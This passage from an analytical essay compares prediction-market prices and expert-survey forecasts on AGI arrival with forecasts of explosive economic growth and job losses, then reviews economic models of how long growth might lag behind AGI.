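For 2035, the growth price was 25% on 25 May 2025 and the AGI price was 74% on 7 June. If explosive growth can't happen without AGI, these prices put the chance of explosive growth by 2035, given AGI by then, at 25/74, or 34%. That is the maximum, because any chance of explosive growth without AGI lowers it. If 5 of the 25 percentage points came from futures without AGI, the chance would be 20/74, or 27%.

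| Deadline | Explosive growth | AGI (7 June 2025) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 3% (9 July 2025) | 14% | 21% |
| Before 2035 | 25% (25 May 2025) | 74% | 34% |
| Before 2043 | 45% (1 July 2025) | 83% | 54% |

The 2043 prices for AGI and explosive growth added up to 128%, which implied at least a 28% chance that both would happen by then. The implied chance of explosive growth by 2043, given AGI by then, was therefore between 34% and 54%, regardless of what else might cause a boom.

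A low ratio can mean that traders doubt explosive growth will follow AGI, or that they expect it to come after the deadline, since AGI may arrive just before it. Using an earlier deadline for AGI gives growth more time. Traders gave AGI before 2030 a 56% chance, so the chance of explosive growth before 2035, given AGI before 2030, was at most 45%. For AGI before 2033 and growth before 2043, the chance was at most about 63%. Even with at least ten years for explosive growth to follow AGI, these traders were far from certain that it would.

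They also expected some long delays. Moving the deadline from 2035 to 2043 adds 20 points to the growth price but only nine to the AGI price. At least 11 of those 20 points must come from futures where AGI arrives before 2035 and growth follows after 2035, or where growth comes without AGI. The AGI price passes 50% for a deadline of early 2029, and the growth price would pass it for a deadline of about 2045 if it kept rising at the same rate. That implies a lag of 16 years, not far from the 20½ years on Metaculus in the first half of 2025.

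### A "normal" US economy in 2029

A pair of Manifold prices from April 2026 is closer in date. The writer Freddie deBoer had offered the blogger Scott Alexander a bet that the US economy would still be normal, by a long list of measures, on 14 February 2029. Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal* has a separate price for each condition in the bet. The table divides the chance that each condition fails by the 29% price of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?* a day earlier.

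| Departure from normal by February 2029 | Chance | Ratio to AGI before 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| An occupational category loses at least half its jobs | 29% | 100% |
| Productivity growth exceeds 8% in a year or 20% over three years | 22% | 76% |
| Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers falls by more than 45% | 15% | 52% |
| US output rises by more than 35% or falls by more than 30% | 14% | 48% |

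The output ratio is surprisingly high. A rise of 35% in three years requires growth of 10.5% a year, so a boom would have to start well before 2029. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* stood at 15%. That leaves about half of the 29% for AGI arriving during 2028, which would probably be too late to cause such a boom. If only AGI before 2028 could move output that far, the 14% chance of a huge boom or collapse would imply a 93% chance of one once AGI arrived (14% divided by 15%). It is hard to believe traders were that confident. They may have expected upheaval without AGI, or one of the prices may be wrong.

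Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* was priced at 61% in February 2026, with 182 traders. This implies a 39% chance that at least one of the bet's conditions fails, even though some are very loose, such as unemployment of no more than 18%. That chance is higher than the April price for AGI before 2029, so some of the failures would have to happen without AGI.

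Traders also seem to expect AI to affect the economy before it qualifies as AGI. Alexander's Manifold market, *By 2028, will there be a visible break in trend line*, covers US output, output per person, unemployment and productivity. A break counts only if most economists attribute it directly to AI, and a crash after an AI investment bubble doesn't count. In the comments, one trader asked why the price was lower than an AGI market's. Another replied that it should be, because a new technology's effects take time to appear in the statistics and an impressive system might not transform the economy immediately. These traders, at least, treated capability and impact as related.

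The order seems to have reversed since then. The visible-break market stood at 31% in the Manifold copy of 17 December 2025. AGI before 2028 was at 33% six months earlier and 15% five months later, so the ratio was probably above 100%, too high to be a useful limit. (*AI Employment Futures* lists the visible break at 44% for February 2026. It also puts Metaculus's date for transformative AI at about 2030, ten years earlier than the Longterm Wiki copy from that month, so some of its longer-term figures may be out of date.)

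Seven people had traded on Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* by December 2025. They gave a 48% chance that US unemployment would pass 10% before AGI, and a 34% chance that US growth would pass 6%. This definition of AGI requires a score above 95% on a scale where GPT-5 scores only 58%, so economic effects could well come first.

The markets on job losses are much less useful. Manifold's *In what year will AI take 25% of human jobs?* pays out if a broad measure of US unemployment reaches 25%, or if labor force participation falls by a quarter from 62.5%, whatever the cause. A trader on Manifold's *Before what year will AI take 50% of human jobs?* objected that bad economic policy could be enough to meet its criteria. In February 2026, traders on the 25% market gave the 2030s a 29% chance, but the market had no option for "never" or for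 any year before 2030. Its prices show only when traders expect the losses if they happen between 2030 and 2099, so dividing 29% by an AGI price would be meaningless.

The interpolated median date for losing a quarter of jobs is about 2048. The median for losing 90% is only about three years later on Manifold's *In what year will AI take 90% of human jobs?*. Four people had traded a total of 59 mana in that market. Mana is Manifold's play currency, and new users start with 1,000.

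Another Manifold market, *Will AGI cause US nominal GDP to at least double*, had a price of 69% in February 2026 for a doubling between 2025 and 2035. It counts current dollars, so GDP could double without an AGI boom. Growth of 7.2% a year is enough, and inflation of 5% on top of ordinary growth would produce that.

### Real-money prices on Kalshi and Polymarket

Kalshi's AGI contract covers only OpenAI. It pays out if the company announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI, according to the rules on Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page where users of the Solflare crypto wallet can trade the contract. According to the research service Octagon AI, the price in early 2026 was 16% for an announcement before 2027, 28% for one before 2028 and 48% for one before 2030. By 3 April the prices were 15%, 26% and 44%. A trader on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2030?* had quoted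 65% by April 2025.

Kalshi's contract on US unemployment in 2026 covers the same period as the 2027 deadline for OpenAI to announce AGI. It had $189,000 of trading by February, when *AI Employment Futures* listed a 37% chance of a rate above 5%, 17% for above 6%, 9% for above 7% and 4% for above 10%. Dividing these by the 16% chance of an OpenAI announcement gives upper limits on the chances Kalshi traders gave each outcome if OpenAI announced AGI that year. The limit is 56% for unemployment above 7% and 25% for above 10%, while the ratios for the two lower thresholds exceed 100% and so set no limit. The chance for above 10% was presumably lower than 25%, because a severe recession unrelated to AI could account for some of the 4%. US unemployment passed 10% in 1982 and 2020 for reasons other than AI.

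Polymarket also had a price of 4% on unemployment reaching 10% in 2026, with $64,000 traded. The Information reported an 11% to 15% chance on Kalshi and Polymarket that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year, apparently 2026. If Polymarket's AGI price was in that range, its unemployment price was 27% to 36% of its AGI price.

None of this shows much about the economy after AGI. If OpenAI had announced AGI in September 2026, employers would have had less than four months to lay off millions of people before the unemployment contracts expired. Kalshi's contracts on unemployment in 2029 would better match the AGI contract that runs to the end of that year. *AI Employment Futures* lists them without a price and leaves them out of its model because of "insufficient grounding". None of these real-money contracts covers explosive growth, so the only ratios here for explosive growth come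 from play-money markets.

### Why long-dated prices can mislead

A trader who spots a wrong price for 2035 has little reason to correct it. Suppose a trader in May 2025 thought the chance of explosive growth before 2035 was 10%, when the price was 25%. Betting against it would cost 75 mana for every 100 paid out. The expected payout would be 90, a gain of 20% over almost ten years, or less than 2% a year. The trader could instead use that mana on markets that finish next week.

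Low prices are especially hard to push down, because betting against a 3% price can't earn much more than 3%. In April 2025, the price on Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 10000%* was 3% for growth that high in a single year before 2027. Three months later, Manifold's price for 30% growth by the same deadline was also 3%. Taken literally, the two prices imply that if world output rose by 30% in a single year before 2027, it would also rise a hundredfold in a year. So the 21% ratio for 2027 is probably useless.

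The 2035 prices have a similar problem. Traders gave a year of hundredfold growth before 2035 a 14% chance, while Manifold's *World GDP grows by an order of magnitude in 10 years?* gave a tenfold rise by 2035 a 10% chance in July 2025, even though that is a much smaller increase. One of these markets had only 14 traders and the other 17. Barnett's growth markets had only 19 to 44 each.

Having many traders doesn't guarantee a stable price either. About 1,100 people have traded on Manifold's *AGI When?*, which is about a long, adversarial Turing test. Its expected year was 2032 in December 2025, 2036 in March 2026 and 2046 in May. Metaculus's AGI date moved by only two months between February and June. Manifold's figure is an average rather than a median, and "2049" includes all later years, but an average of 2046 still doesn't fit the 29% price for AGI before 2029. Even if the remaining 71%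 were all on 2049, the average would be no later than 2043.

The rules for settling AGI markets can also change their prices. The creator of Manifold's yearly AGI series has left, and since November 2025 moderators have followed a separate market on the year of AGI. If that market rules out AGI by a given deadline, they settle the matching market as "no". If it supports AGI, they still examine the case closely. On Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, a trader suggested that the price had fallen because people expected moderators to be more conservative than the creator. Some of the fall since mid-2025 is due to time passing without AGI, but any expectation of stricter moderators also lowers the AGI price and raises the ratio.

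Kalshi's rule could have the opposite effect. Ånestrand's *Forecasting AGI* (2025) warns that an announcement isn't the same as AGI, and that a company might make one for marketing reasons. The AGI price would then be too high, and the ratio too low. But the contract wouldn't pay out if another company built AGI and OpenAI announced nothing.

Winnings may also be worth less in the futures where a trader is right. AI Impacts points out that a market can't reward people for predicting an outcome that prevents the payout, such as human extinction. Explosive growth poses a milder version of this problem, because an extra $100 means less to someone who has become rich. For this reason, Barnett and Bryan Caplan set the stakes of their growth bet in units of the S&P 500 share index (Caplan, *Explosive Growth Bet*).

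The effect on prices could be large. If p is the chance of explosive growth and winnings are worth v times as much in those futures as in others, a trader is willing to pay up to:

price = pv / (pv + 1 − p)

With p at 40% and v at one half, the price is 0.2/0.8, or 25%, so traders who gave explosive growth before 2035 a 40% chance could have produced Manifold's 25% price. If the 74% AGI price needed no such correction, the upper limit on the probability of explosive growth given AGI would rise from 34% to 54%.

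A commenter on another Manifold market about AGI noted that traders don't have to hold their bets until the market resolves. They can buy now and sell once others have raised the price, while the winnings are still worth having. That works only if enough other people trade, and Barnett's 2035 market had attracted 44 traders.

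## Surveys that put both questions to the same people

When AGI and economic forecasts on Metaculus or in the prediction markets don't match, the reason may always be that different people made them. Surveys in which everyone answers both questions rule out that explanation. They can also show whether the people who expect the fastest AI progress also expect the most economic growth.

The Forecasting Research Institute has been involved in three such studies since 2022. Their respondents link AI to economic growth, but most expect a far smaller effect than the Metaculus crowd does, even from AI that can do most jobs cheaply.

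### The 2022 tournament

The institute's 2022 tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other large-scale risks. They worked in teams for four months and finished in October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. In a follow-up survey that winter, participants answered alone and without rewards for accuracy. The survey defined AGI in economic terms, as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor or an equally profound change. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the answers alongside forecasts of a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%.

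| Median forecast | Superforecasters (78) | All experts (58 or 59) | AI specialists among them (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| A year of over 15% growth by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| A year of over 15% growth by 2100 | 3% | 10% | 5% |

Dividing the 2070 growth forecast by the AGI forecast gives a rough upper limit on the chance of such growth by 2070 if AGI arrives by then. The limit is 29% for superforecasters, 64% for all experts and 75% for the AI specialists. The superforecasters' figure is remarkably low, given that the definition of AGI requires machines that can replace workers cheaply or have changed the world just as profoundly in some other way.

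The growth forecasts for 2100 should be at least as high as those for 2070, because any such year before 2070 also comes before 2100, but they are lower in all three groups. Taking medians can't explain this, because if everyone gives 2100 at least as high a chance as 2070, the median for 2100 must be at least as high too. Among the 23 AI specialists, at least 12 gave 15% or more for 2070 and at least 12 gave 5% or less for 2100. If the same 23 people answered both questions, as the matching numbers suggest, at least one of them gave both answers.

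Both questions use the same 115% threshold, so the answers do contradict each other. But the survey presented growth by 2070 as the definition of "transformative AI", while the question about 2100 mentioned only world output. Respondents may have thought about AI when answering one and about economic history when answering the other. If so, some people keep the two subjects apart when nothing in the question connects them. For superforecasters the contradiction is less than one percentage point, which could be due to haste. For the AI specialists it matters much more, because their 5% for 2100 implies at most a 25% chance of fast growth after AGI by 2070, compared with the 75% limit from their other answer.

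The AGI answers were also inconsistent. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. Among experts, the shares were 36% and 61%. The two extra years can't explain differences that large.

The tournament itself offered rewards for good forecasts and asked separately whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. Superforecasters who later took the survey had put the chance of this at 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. They put the chance of a year of over 15% growth by 2100 at only 2.75%. These figures imply that even if AGI came by 2050, leaving at least half a century for growth to follow, the chance of such growth would be at most about 13%. The same limit is 37% for all experts and 54% for AI specialists, but only ten experts, five of them AI specialists, had answered the growth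 question.

In the autumn of 2024, the Metaculus crowd gave a 57% chance of 30% growth within 15 years of human-level AI. The tournament's superforecasters were far more doubtful that growth would reach even 15%, though their question allowed several times as long. Slow adoption alone can't explain their answer, so most of them must have thought that AGI would never raise world growth to 15%.

### Three scenarios for AI in 2030

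Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, examined the link more directly. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked five groups of people to forecast the US economy, both all things considered and on the assumption that AI had reached a particular level by the end of 2030. They described three levels:

- Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
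- Under moderate progress, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days. Robot taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- Under rapid progress, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and clerical worker, and compresses years of research into months or days. Robots can work in any home or factory.

In the scenarios, a capability counts only if an AI system can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person. Metaculus's AGI criteria don't include this condition. The scenarios don't specify how widely AI is adopted, so laws, habits or slow-moving firms could still keep capable systems out of use.

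Respondents estimated the chance that a panel of experts at the end of 2030 would choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. In the table, "AI experts" means the 27 people from AI companies and the 25 AI policy researchers combined.

| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists (69) | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts (52) | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
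| Superforecasters (38) | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public (401) | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The groups gave surprisingly similar forecasts. Even AI experts gave rapid progress only a 16% chance, whereas the October 2025 Metaculus forecast put the chance of AGI by November 2030 at about 38%. Both figures can be reasonable because the rapid scenario requires much more than the Metaculus criteria.

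The respondents put in far more effort than most people who forecast on a website. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid specialists by the hour and offered prizes for the best explanations. The workload probably discouraged many people. Of the 4,866 experts contacted, only 147 finished, and 121 of those met the selection criteria. Two of the economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names.

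### Growth and work in each scenario

The forecasts for 2025 to 2029 are of little use for estimating the lag between AI progress and economic growth. The period ends a year before the date the scenarios describe, so rapid progress could come after it. All four groups expected growth to average 2.4% or 2.5% a year, and 3.3% to 3.7% under rapid progress.

The later forecasts are a better test, because they allow about 15 years for AI to spread.

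| Median forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | All things considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US growth a year, 2045–2049** | | | | |
| Economists | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| **US labor force participation, 2050** | | | | |
| Economists | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| AI experts | 59.7% | 59.0% | 54.0% | 59.7% |
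| Superforecasters | 59.1% | 58.0% | 54.6% | 58.2% |

The median forecast from economists and AI experts together is 4% growth under rapid progress. The general public expects 4.5% growth in that scenario and participation of about 58%.

Every group expects faster AI progress to bring higher growth and fewer people in the labor force. But going from slow to rapid progress adds only 1.5 points to the economists' growth forecast and 2.7 points to the AI experts'. Doubt about AI progress is therefore only a small part of why the economists forecast just 2.5% growth, since their forecast would rise by only one point if they were certain of rapid progress.

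These forecasts are far below Metaculus's roughly 60% chance of a year of 30% world growth within 15 years of human-level AI. Under rapid AI progress, the median economist and the median superforecaster gave a 10% chance that US growth would average more than 7% in 2045–2049. For the AI experts, the growth rate with the same 10% chance of being exceeded was 9.3%.

Metaculus asks about the whole world and counts a single year, while the survey asks about the US over five particular years, so a boom in the 2030s could be over before the survey's period begins. Some economists in the survey did expect growth to be highest while firms adopted AI and then fall. But this would reconcile the forecasts only if respondents expected a huge boom followed by a return to 3% or 4% growth. One of these economists compared the fast phase to the spread of computers and the internet, which never brought US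 growth anywhere near 30%. Karger and colleagues report that respondents repeatedly cited slow adoption, infrastructure bottlenecks, political instability and demographic change as reasons why even very capable AI probably wouldn't have unprecedented effects in the near term.

The survey may also have discouraged high forecasts. Its forecasting page showed a chart of past growth, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge could have anchored respondents to past rates. Respondents who spend hours looking at a line that rarely rises above 5% may hesitate to enter 20%.

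The economists' employment forecasts are also much milder than those on Metaculus. Under rapid progress, they expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 and 6% of those to be unemployed, which would leave about 52% of adults with jobs. The Metaculus median for five years after AGI was 39.7%. Under slow progress, the economists expected labour force participation of 59.2%. Faster AI therefore accounts for about four points of the forecast fall from today's 62%, or about ten million people at today's population, and ageing and other trends account for the rest.

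This participation forecast is less solid than the growth forecast because it depends heavily on how the researchers weighted the economists. The sample had too many Europeans and too few people with long careers, so the researchers gave more weight to experienced economists and those in North America. That lowered the participation forecast under rapid progress from 58% to 55% and the growth forecast from 4.0% to 3.5%. The economists given more weight apparently expect AI to push more people out of work and produce less growth.

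### Consistency within each person's answers

The survey's scenarios are meant to cover every possibility, so a person's overall forecast has to lie between their lowest and highest scenario forecasts. This makes one kind of contradiction easy to spot. Someone who expects growth of 2%, 3% or 4% depending on AI can't consistently expect 5% overall.

The researchers contacted specialists who broke this rule and let them revise their answers, then dropped any growth forecast that still broke it. They kept the 2045–2049 forecasts of 64 of the 69 economists, 47 of the 52 AI experts and 35 of the 38 superforecasters. Members of the public got no such reminder, and 115 of the 401 broke the rule. Most specialists can thus give consistent answers when the scenarios are in front of them and someone points out mistakes, but Metaculus offers its users neither form of help.

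Staying within the range is a weak requirement, because it ignores the probabilities. A stricter test multiplies each scenario forecast by its probability and adds up the results. For the economists' 2045–2049 forecasts, this gives:

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.8% + 0.140 × 3.5% = 2.6%

Their overall median was 2.5%, which fits very well. The superforecasters' figures also come to 2.6%, against an overall median of 2.5%. The AI experts' figures fit less well, at 3.7% from the scenarios and 3.0% overall. Combining a group's averages and medians is too crude to prove that any individual expert was inconsistent, but as a group they seem to have given AI less weight in their overall forecast than their scenario answers imply.

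The researchers ran a similar check on each person's answers, but with a very loose limit. They flagged an answer only if the overall forecast and the scenario-based figure differed by more than five times the overall forecast. Someone who forecast 2.5% overall could have given scenarios that implied 14% and still passed. The check would catch typing errors but miss most people who forgot about AI when giving their overall forecast.

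Another check flagged any growth forecast above 30% a year as a possible mistake, so a specialist who expected explosive growth would have received an email asking them to review their forecast. Respondents could keep such forecasts, and the medians hardly changed after the checks. The largest change among the specialists' rapid-scenario growth forecasts was a fall from 4.5% to 4.0% for superforecasters in 2045–2049.

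### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about its effects

The survey suggests that people disagree about future growth more because they expect different economic effects from powerful AI than because they differ on how likely such AI is. The researcher Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that different views of its likelihood were the main source of disagreement.

Karger and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's forecasts and split the total variance, a measure of spread, into its sources. About 80% of the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2045–2049 comes from each person's own uncertainty. Another 19.4% comes from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how likely rapid progress is. For participation in 2050, these two kinds of disagreement account for 39.7% and 0.2% of the variance.

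The figure for disagreement about AI is tiny because economists expect AI to have a modest effect. If rapid progress adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth, raising the probability of rapid progress from 10% to 20% adds only 0.15 points to the overall forecast. Economists' forecasts of growth under rapid progress differ much more, with an interquartile range of 3.0% to 4.5%.

This result may not hold for other groups. Among people who expected rapid AI to bring 30% growth, the same ten points of probability would add almost three points to the growth forecast, so disagreement about AI would have a large effect on that forecast.

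The method also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, even though economists disagree most about the chance of slow progress, with an interquartile range of 17% to 60%. Separating the scenarios would probably change little, because the growth forecasts for the two are less than a percentage point apart. A more serious problem is that respondents may have pictured different AI when reading the same description. Those who departed from the description mostly imagined faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics. An economist who ignores the robots in the rapid scenario may forecast low growth because of doubts about AI, but the calculation would count this as disagreement about economics.

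We can infer almost nothing about someone's economic forecast from their beliefs about AI progress. As expected, economists who gave rapid progress an above-median chance forecast higher growth for 2045–2049, with a median of 3.0% compared with 2.5% for the others. But they also forecast higher participation in 2050, at 60% compared with 58%. Among the general public, the people most confident of rapid progress forecast lower growth than everyone else, at 2.5% compared with 3.2%.

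Beliefs about growth and work were much more consistent with each other. About 23% of economists, 36% of AI experts and 29% of superforecasters thought growth would average at least 5% in 2025–2029 in the rapid-progress scenario. Economists who expected such high growth forecast labor force participation of 46.6% in 2050 in that scenario, compared with 58% among other economists. For superforecasters the figures were 30% and 59%, although only ten of them were in the high-growth group. This split makes it more plausible that Metaculus's medians for growth and employment after AGI also fall between two camps.

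Some respondents were much further from the median. One economist put the limit on sustainable growth at about 20% a year. Another gave 20% as the best case for 2050 and −100% as the worst, because they saw at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. A superforecaster reached an overall forecast of 8% for 2050 by multiplying the postwar boom's growth rate by 1.5, assuming that AI, quantum computers and fusion power would remove most of the old limits. These views barely affect a median, so the published forecast would still be close to 2.5% even if a handful of people were certain of explosive growth.

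### The institute's standing panel

The institute also surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. In February 2026, 231 of these experts, 55 superforecasters and 706 members of the public answered a shorter version of the survey.

| Median forecast, economists and AI experts | Main survey | Standing panel, with computer scientists |
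|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress by 2030 | 10% | 20% |
| US growth a year, 2045–2049, all things considered | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| US growth a year, 2045–2049, rapid progress | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| US labor force participation in 2050, rapid progress | 55% | 52% |

The chance of rapid AI progress is twice as high in the panel as in the main survey, but the overall growth forecasts differ by only 0.1 points. Even if rapid progress adds 1.5 to 2.5 points to growth, another ten points of probability should raise the overall forecast by only about 0.2 points. The comparison therefore can't distinguish a weak link between the AI and growth forecasts from no link at all, especially since economists make up 57% of the experts in the main survey and only 23% of those in the panel.

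The panel's 51 computer scientists expected larger effects. Their median for growth under rapid progress was 5.5%, still far from explosive, and their median for participation in 2050 was 50%, with an interquartile range of 30% to 57%.

The same panel also forecast AGI in April and May 2026. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Assuming that happened, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. This demanding definition helps explain why the panel's date is so much later than Metaculus's.

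These answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). In February, the panel's experts had given a 10% chance that US growth would average more than 6% in 2045–2049. Someone who held both beliefs could put the chance of such growth, given AGI by 2050, at no more than 25% (10/40). In some of those cases, AGI would arrive too late to affect growth in the late 2040s. If the chance of AGI by 2045 were 30%, which is only a guess, the limit would rise to a third. Growth in the late 2040s would then average 6% or less in at least two thirds of the futures where AGI arrived by 2045, even though machines could outperform nearly every office worker.

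## How long economic change could take after AGI

Between the AGI date and a year of explosive growth, AI has to go from passing tests to doing most jobs, and then to costing less than the people who do those jobs now. Firms have to adopt it and build the chips, robots and power stations it needs. The extra production then has to show up in official output figures.

These delays add up only if each step waits for the one before. Office software may well be replacing workers before AI can build the model car, and the lag after AGI would then be short because the economic change had started before the AGI date.

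### From passing tests to replacing workers

Even when an AI system can do a job, someone still has to trust its work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the main limit on growth is the cost of human verification, not the cost of automation. If checking an AI's work takes a person a quarter as long as doing the work themselves, their output can rise at most fourfold, however fast the AI is.

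The price of AI labor is also very uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put the computing cost of one AI worker at about $15,000, assuming that it needs as much computation as a human brain. Robots would cost extra. With a higher estimate of the brain's computation, the computing cost is ten times as much, which is more than most workers earn. They estimate that hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, so a tenfold fall would take around eight years. This uncertainty alone could lengthen the lag from three years to eleven.

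Businesses have usually been slow to adopt new technologies. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises a Goldman Sachs finding that past productivity booms began about 20 years after the breakthrough, once around half of businesses had adopted the technology. Electricity took about 30 years to raise productivity, according to another study in the same collection. Single occupations can change faster. For example, photographic processing lost half its jobs in five years.

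### Growth when output can buy workers

The case for a short lag is that a country can use its output to add AI workers, which it can't do with human workers. If the number of workers stays fixed, each extra machine adds less to output than the one before. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, 10% more capital alone adds only about 3% to output. If output can also buy AI workers, 10% more of both capital and workers adds 10%. The saving that funds the next round of investment then rises by 10% too, so growth doesn't fade.

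If we ignore wear and new technology, an economy's growth rate is the share of output it saves divided by the value of the AI workers, machines and buildings it needs for each dollar of annual output. For example, an economy that produces $100 a year and saves $20 of it would grow at an annual rate of 20% divided by that value.

| AI workers, machines and buildings needed to produce $100 a year | Annual growth |
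|---|---|
| $300 | 6.7% |
| $100 | 20% |
| $67 | 30% |

Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth passes 30% if AI workers cost $15,000 each and the economy saves at least 20% of its output, an ordinary rate for a rich country. If AI workers and capital wear out at 30% a year, the required saving rate doubles to 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached.

Their result corresponds to the last row of the table, which makes a demanding assumption. Machines and buildings alone are now worth around three times a rich country's annual output. In the model, all capital, including the AI workers, would be worth two thirds of annual output. The equations allow this because cheap labor can replace almost any amount of equipment, but it is hard to see how a steelworks or a chip factory could make that substitution. If new production needed as much equipment as today's, growth at a 20% saving rate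 would stay below 7% even with free AI workers. That is close to the 7.41% the Metaculus crowd forecasts for the five years after AGI.

Better technology could loosen this limit, because AI workers can do both research and production. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes a loop in which more ideas raise output, more output pays for more AI systems, and those systems produce more ideas. Human population growth was part of a similar loop for most of history, when more food meant more people. That loop ended around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children, and growth in output per person in the leading economies then settled at about 2% a year.

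The loop can speed up growth even though new ideas are getting harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. Doubling AI workers, capital and research together would therefore multiply output by about 2.5, and each round would produce enough output to support a larger one.

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* gets fast growth from a simpler model without this research loop. Computers first do the few jobs where their advantage is greatest, and human wages rise. Once computers are cheap enough to do most jobs, the number of machine workers can grow as fast as computer prices fall. According to the Metaculus essay on AGI and the economy, growth in the model rises from 4.3% to 45% a year, so output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The boom starts when machines become cheap, so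 a laboratory demonstration years earlier would not change its date.

None of these authors treats explosive growth as certain. Davidson gives it a chance of more than one third if robots can do every human task more cheaply than people. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and judge each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it, but they conclude that explosive growth this century is only "about as likely as not" if AGI arrives this century. They call estimates below 20% unreasonably low. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on the same question, one participant gives 65% and the other 10% to 20%.

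The Metaculus crowd is more confident than most of these specialists, since its growth date implied about a 73% chance that explosive growth would ever follow AGI. If forecasters adopted Erdil and Besiroglu's 50% chance and expected explosive growth only from AI, their median growth date would fall after 2100. The implied lag between AGI and explosive growth would then be around 70 years, even if explosive growth, whenever it occurred, started soon after AGI.

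### Tasks that only people can do

A hospital with unlimited AI diagnosis still can't treat more patients than its nurses can look after. Economists call tasks like nursing in this example bottlenecks or weak links. How much they hold back output depends on the share of tasks that only people can do (f) and on how well more of one task makes up for less of another, usually measured by the elasticity of substitution (σ). When σ is zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, and as σ rises, it can manage with less of the scarce tasks.

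If AI does all the other tasks in unlimited amounts, and the workers it displaces all move to the tasks that remain, output rises by a factor of:

f^(−1/(1 − σ))

If the displaced workers stay idle, the factor is only f^(−σ/(1 − σ)). With σ at one half, these become 1/f² and 1/f.

| Share of tasks that only people can do | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they all move |
|---|---|---|
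| 90% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 16 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times |

The 100-fold rise in the bottom row is one of Erdil and Besiroglu's examples. They argue that bottlenecks this mild would still allow explosive growth. In a harsher case, where people do a quarter of tasks and σ is one third, they get an eightfold rise. That rise would average 30% a year if it took about eight years, but 11% a year if it took twenty.

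The eightfold figure also assumes that every displaced worker can change occupations, for example from accounting to nursing. If none can, output only doubles. The supply of AI will be limited at first, too. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, while the human workforce is more than thirty times larger.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the weak-link idea to American economic history. They find that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Past automation helped mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to fast-improving machines, but the tasks left to people hold back total output. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Jones and Tonetti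 project that output will be 4% higher by 2040, and that a growth explosion will perhaps be detectable some time after 2100.

The projections depend heavily on how quickly automation spreads. According to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, believing that automation will come sooner than the scenario assumes. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Jones writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. Both camps accept that bottlenecks matter and disagree mainly about how long they will last.

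Daron Acemoglu's much-cited estimate concerns a far weaker kind of AI. As Cunningham sets out the calculation, AI could affect 20% of US tasks, and automating 23% of those would be profitable within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all tasks. With labor savings of 27% on each, productivity rises by at most 0.71% over the decade, or 0.53% after allowing for tasks that are hard to learn. (*Some Simple Economics of AGI* gives the first figure as 0.66%, from a later version.)

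Aghion and Bunel used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and got 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's figure. Both figures are estimates for current AI, not forecasts for AGI. Even if Acemoglu's cost savings applied to every task in the economy, they would add only about 15% over ten years, because the formula leaves out growth in the number of AI workers and any research they might do.

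### Construction, regulation and uncounted gains

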